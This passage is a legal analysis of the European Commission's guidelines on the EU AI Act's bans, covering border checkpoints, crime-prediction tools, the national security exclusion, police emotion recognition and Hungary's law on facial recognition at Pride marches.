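The European Commission kept the exclusion but limited it to the checkpoint. A crossing point is not a public place, but the street leading to it and a nearby forest normally are (paragraph 316). In an airport, the ban covers the common areas but not the passport desks (paragraph 317). According to a footnote, border control does not include the wider border area, which can extend 50 kilometres on either side.

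This is probably as far as the Commission could go. The exclusion has less legal force because it appears in recital 19 rather than in the Article 3 definition, but guidelines that contradicted such a clear statement from lawmakers would have been easy to challenge. People crossing the border, the group CDT Europe was most worried about, still have no protection under this ban.

### Crime prediction

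Article 5(1)(d) bans crime prediction based solely on profiling or personal characteristics, such as nationality, debts or type of car. The ban doesn't apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity.

Lazaro Cabrera read this to mean that the ban applies only when a system makes its predictions "in a vacuum". Police could keep using predictive tools by presenting them as support for an officer's judgement. She was equally concerned about the courts, where tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend could qualify for the same exception.

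The word "solely" makes the ban easy to evade in theory, since a police force could add one more piece of data and argue that the score is no longer based on profiling alone. The European Commission tried to prevent this in paragraph 202 of the guidelines, which requires any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". The human assessment must also already be based on facts (paragraph 206), so an officer who only approves a score doesn't satisfy the exception.

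Under these tests, police may not predict terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The Commission also considers it likely to be illegal for a system to rate children as future offenders partly because a sibling or friend has a high score.

Predictions about places are still legal, as the questionnaire had proposed. A police force may use AI to score districts for burglary risk and send patrols accordingly (paragraph 212). If it then uses a district's score to rate someone who lives there, that counts as a prediction about that person (paragraph 213). This limit is sensible, but it doesn't help residents who see more patrols because of a score based on past crime figures. The ban concerns individuals, so the Commission could not have extended it to districts.

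As Lazaro Cabrera feared, the guidelines allow some tools that predict reoffending. Paragraph 214 lists several permitted uses, including a tool that helps decide whether to release a prisoner early and one that helps a judge decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. The training data for the judge's tool include the criminal histories of people in similar cases, along with age group, social behaviour, income and employment status. The judge's decision concerns what the defendant might do next, but the exception covers involvement in a criminal activity, which more naturally describes something that has already happened or is under way.

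The Commission could therefore have been stricter, either by requiring the facts to be about the defendant's own conduct or by leaving out the pre-trial example. It chose instead to reassure courts about a use that rights groups consider dangerous. It could not have excluded every such tool, because the Act lists some systems that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk, which implies that they are legal.

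In paragraph 190 of the guidelines, the European Commission says that crime prediction systems can help police forces with few resources work more efficiently and act before a crime happens, but that historical data may reinforce bias and cause police to overlook individual circumstances.

The ban is also limited to criminal offences, so authorities may predict minor traffic offences (paragraph 217). It normally doesn't apply to a company that profiles customers to protect its own business (paragraph 210).

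### National security

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Lazaro Cabrera argued that police could exploit this by relabelling their work. Her example is a search for a terrorism suspect at a large event, which police could describe as either law enforcement or national security. If they called it national security, they would not need the approval, impact assessment or national law that the Act otherwise requires.

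The guidelines make this harder, because whether the Act applies depends on the system's purpose, not on who uses it (paragraph 22). The European Commission says the Act applies whenever police use AI to prevent, detect or investigate crimes, or to guard against threats to public security (paragraph 27). On that reading, the police in her example need approval. Companies that sell one system for both purposes also have to comply with the Act (paragraph 25).

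But an intelligence agency could run the same search at the same event. Under paragraph 26, the Act doesn't cover real-time identification used to gather intelligence for national security, even if a private company does it for the agency. The guidelines don't explain what happens when the agency passes a match to the police. Under paragraph 24, however, a system falls under the Act once someone uses it for law enforcement, even temporarily. That would help a defendant whose lawyer found out where the match came from.

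The Commission could not have removed the exclusion, which is in Article 2(3) and reflects the EU treaties, but it could have addressed the sharing of matches. Both Lazaro Cabrera and the Commission cite the 2020 *Privacy International* judgment, in which the Court of Justice held that governments can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. That judgment is of limited use here because EU law itself creates the exclusion.

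### Police and emotion recognition

The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, so police may use the technology on the public. Lazaro Cabrera noted that police don't always have to tell people they are using it, because the Act waives that duty when the law permits using the system to detect, prevent or investigate crimes. The Act requires "appropriate safeguards" in these cases but doesn't describe them.

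In one of the European Commission's examples, police scan the emotions of football fans, and when the system detects possible aggression, it starts live facial recognition in that part of the stadium to find known hooligans. The emotion scanning is legal but high-risk. The identification is illegal, particularly because no person decides that it is needed. The Commission applied the Act correctly, but it is odd that police may act on a guess about a fan's mood when they may not use live facial recognition to identify him.

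### National laws and the Hungarian dispute

The practical effect of the exceptions depends on national law. A government that adopts such a law must notify the Commission within 30 days, and the Commission is to publish it. Notification doesn't mean the law complies with the Act (paragraph 415). Governments may also set stricter rules. Ireland and Denmark can choose not to apply some of the policing rules because they have opt-outs from the EU's justice policies.

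In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches and to use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending a banned march is a minor offence punishable by a fine. Civil liberties groups argued that the law breached Article 5.

If the police identify marchers in real time, the groups have a strong case. The offence is not listed in Annex II and falls far below the four-year threshold, and a peaceful march is not an imminent threat to anyone's life. Hungary could reply that the offence is administrative, so identifying the marchers is not law enforcement. The European Commission rejects a similar argument about crime prediction, on the grounds that national labels do not determine whether an offence is criminal (paragraph 218).

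If the police match the faces afterwards, as in CDT Europe's protest example, the marchers have little case under Article 5 and would have to rely on data protection law and on rulings such as *Glukhin*. Where the ban does apply, they can ask a national court for an injunction without waiting for a regulator (paragraph 432).
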